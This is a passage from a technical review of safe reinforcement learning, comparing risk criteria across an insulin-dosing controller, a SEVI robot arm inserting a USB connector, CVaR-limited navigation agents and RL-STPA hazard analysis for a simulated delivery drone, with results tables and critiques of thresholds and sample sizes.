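| Controller | Adults: in range | Below 70 | Above 180 | Adolescents: in range | Below 70 | Above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
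| Risk-gated | 82.0 | 4.2 | 13.8 | 71.6 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
| PID | 80.4 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 66.6 | 20.3 | 13.1 |
| PPO | 77.3 | 2.2 | 20.5 | 65.7 | 13.8 | 20.5 |
| Safe-PPO | 76.0 | 1.9 | 22.1 | 66.3 | 13.3 | 20.4 |
| Belief planner | 74.4 | 11.6 | 14.0 | 56.9 | 10.0 | 33.1 |

The risk-gated controller kept both adolescents and adults in the target blood sugar range for longest, though results varied widely between patients. Among adolescents, it beat Safe-PPO on all three measures. Adults had low blood sugar for about an hour a day under the risk-gated controller, compared with 27 minutes under Safe-PPO, but they spent 8.3 percentage points less time with high blood sugar. Safe-PPO is the better choice for adults if an hour of low blood sugar is more than 3.6 times as bad as an hour of high blood sugar. Liu and colleagues rank the controllers by their average place on the three measures, which hides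 the need to weigh low blood sugar against high.

Limiting the average time below 70 to at most 4 per cent would have changed the result. For adults, the risk-gated controller would have narrowly failed and Safe-PPO would have passed. None of the controllers would have passed for adolescents. Time below 70 also does not distinguish a reading of 65 from a far more dangerous one of 40, whereas a limit on the CVaR of the shortfall below 70 would count the 40 as worse. Minimax would be little use, because both too much and too little insulin can kill, so no policy has a tolerable worst case.

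Liu and colleagues set the risk penalty and the threshold of 0.25 by hand. Raising the threshold could substantially increase the time blood sugar spends below 70 mg/dL. A doctor asked to approve the threshold would also find it hard to interpret, because it has no natural unit. In a test of the risk model, the score was above 0.25 almost half the time, so 0.25 can hardly mean a 25 per cent chance of low blood sugar.

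The controller also relied on hand-written rules. A simple teacher policy chose the doses early in training, and fixed safety rules withheld insulin whenever blood sugar was clearly low or falling dangerously. The researchers varied the length of the history, the threshold and the number of value estimates, but these tests don't show how much of the safety came from the fixed rules.

### Learning on a robot arm

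On a physical robot, the agent can do damage while it is still learning. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a robot arm to plug a USB connector into a slot without pressing too hard or touching forbidden parts of a motherboard. One policy learns the task in the usual risk-neutral way. Before each action, a safety critic estimates the discounted probability that the action will lead to a violation, and how uncertain that estimate is. If that probability is at least 0.65 or the uncertainty is at least 0.45, a recovery policy takes over and moves the arm to a safer position.

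This is close to Geibel and Wysotzki's criterion, but it applies a threshold to each action instead of limiting the probability of an error over the whole run. The uncertainty threshold also protects against a wrong model.

Each method had three training sessions of three hours. The table gives the average number of unsafe events per session and the success rate of the final policy.

| Method | Unsafe events | Success rate |
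|---|---|---|
| Task learning alone (SERL) | 56 | 71% |
| Penalty for violations (SAC-C) | 37 | 70% |
| Recovery, with an ordinary risk estimate | 35 | 68% |
| Recovery, with SEVI's risk estimate only | 32 | 66% |
| Recovery, with SEVI's risk and uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

The two versions of SEVI directly test two criteria. With predicted risk alone, the new critic was hardly better than the ordinary one, and slightly worse on a simulated block-pulling task. Adding the uncertainty threshold halved the number of unsafe events on the real arm. Errors in the safety estimate seem to have caused much of the harm, so a stronger aversion to known risks would probably have helped less. Even with the threshold, there were 15 unsafe events in three hours, or one every 12 minutes, and Shithil and Liu offer no guarantee against violations.

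The violation signal is either 0 or 1, so a light scrape counts as much as a cracked circuit board. The arm measures contact force, and a limit on the CVaR of that force would have made the agent more careful about the hardest impacts. A minimax agent would avoid the slot altogether if every insertion attempt could damage the board and staying away carried no such risk.

People supplied much of the safety knowledge by defining the violations, recording examples of failure and guiding the arm through 200 recoveries. The researchers then set both thresholds using 50 successful runs and 50 failed ones. Thresholds set this way depend more on how well the critic separates those runs than on anyone's view of acceptable risk. The critic detected 82 per cent of unsafe runs in familiar conditions, but only 57 per cent when distracting objects or a new cable layout changed the scene.

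### Comparisons on the same tasks

Yang and colleagues compared several criteria on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal and incurred a cost of 1 for every step in a hazardous area. All the agents except the first had a cost limit of 15, but the limit applied to different features of the cost distribution for different agents.

| What the agent limits | Mean cost | Mean of the worst tenth of costs | Mean return |
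|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Mean cost (SAC-Lagrangian) | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| Mean cost (CPO) | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| CVaR of cost, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| CVaR of cost, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| CVaR of cost, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

No agent was best in every column. The agent without a limit had the highest return. Only the most cautious agent kept the mean of its worst tenth below 15, and it had the lowest return. The SAC-Lagrangian agent met its limit on the mean, but its worst runs were far worse than those of the agent without a limit.

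The criterion does not explain all of these differences. Limiting CVaR at α = 0.9 is almost the same as limiting the mean, yet the agent trained that way beat the SAC-Lagrangian agent on all three measures. The training algorithms differ in other ways, and with only three training runs per method, chance may also have contributed. The 300 test runs are enough to estimate the worst tenth but give little information about an accident with a probability of 0.001.

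Liu and colleagues tested their risk-gated controller and ten other methods on two similar navigation tasks. Ordinary PPO earned the most reward on both, at 11.4 and 25.2. PCPO had the lowest costs, at 5.7 and 51.7, but its reward on the first task was negative. The risk-gated controller had the highest ratio of reward to cost on both tasks. That ratio is a questionable way to rank methods, since an agent with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 would beat one with a reward of 100 and a cost of 101. Most of the other methods limit the same mean cost, so these results compare training algorithms more than criteria.

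No criterion was best on every measure in any of these experiments. A designer can learn more from a comparison by first deciding which measure matters for the application.

### Harms that the reward leaves out

A designer also has to find out which harms are possible. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts a form of hazard analysis from conventional safety engineering. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then divide the mission into phases and ask, for each phase, whether the agent could create a hazard by failing to act, acting when it should not, acting at the wrong time, or acting too weakly or for too long. Finally, they test the trained agent under disturbances and use what they find to change its reward or training.

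Senczyszyn and colleagues applied the method to a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest and must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. The drone succeeded in all 20 test flights around a single tree in still air, but it came closer to the tree than allowed. Its success rate fell to 90 per cent with a cluster of three trees, and to 55 per cent with one tree and a wind of 9 metres per second. They concluded that the drone was safe to use in conditions close to those of its training, with winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. So few flights only weakly support that conclusion, since 20 successes out of 20 are consistent with a failure rate of almost 14 per cent.

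They added training in stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but did not report how the retrained drone performed. The analysis relies on people to divide up the mission and can miss rare failures, but it revealed a problem that the success rate did not show. Before the change, a flight that passed too close to a tree counted as a success. Raising θ or lowering α would not have changed that, because a criterion can only account for harms that the reward or cost records. β-pessimistic Q-learning might have kept the drone further away, because one wrong move beside a tree can cause a crash, but only if the reward included a penalty for crashing.
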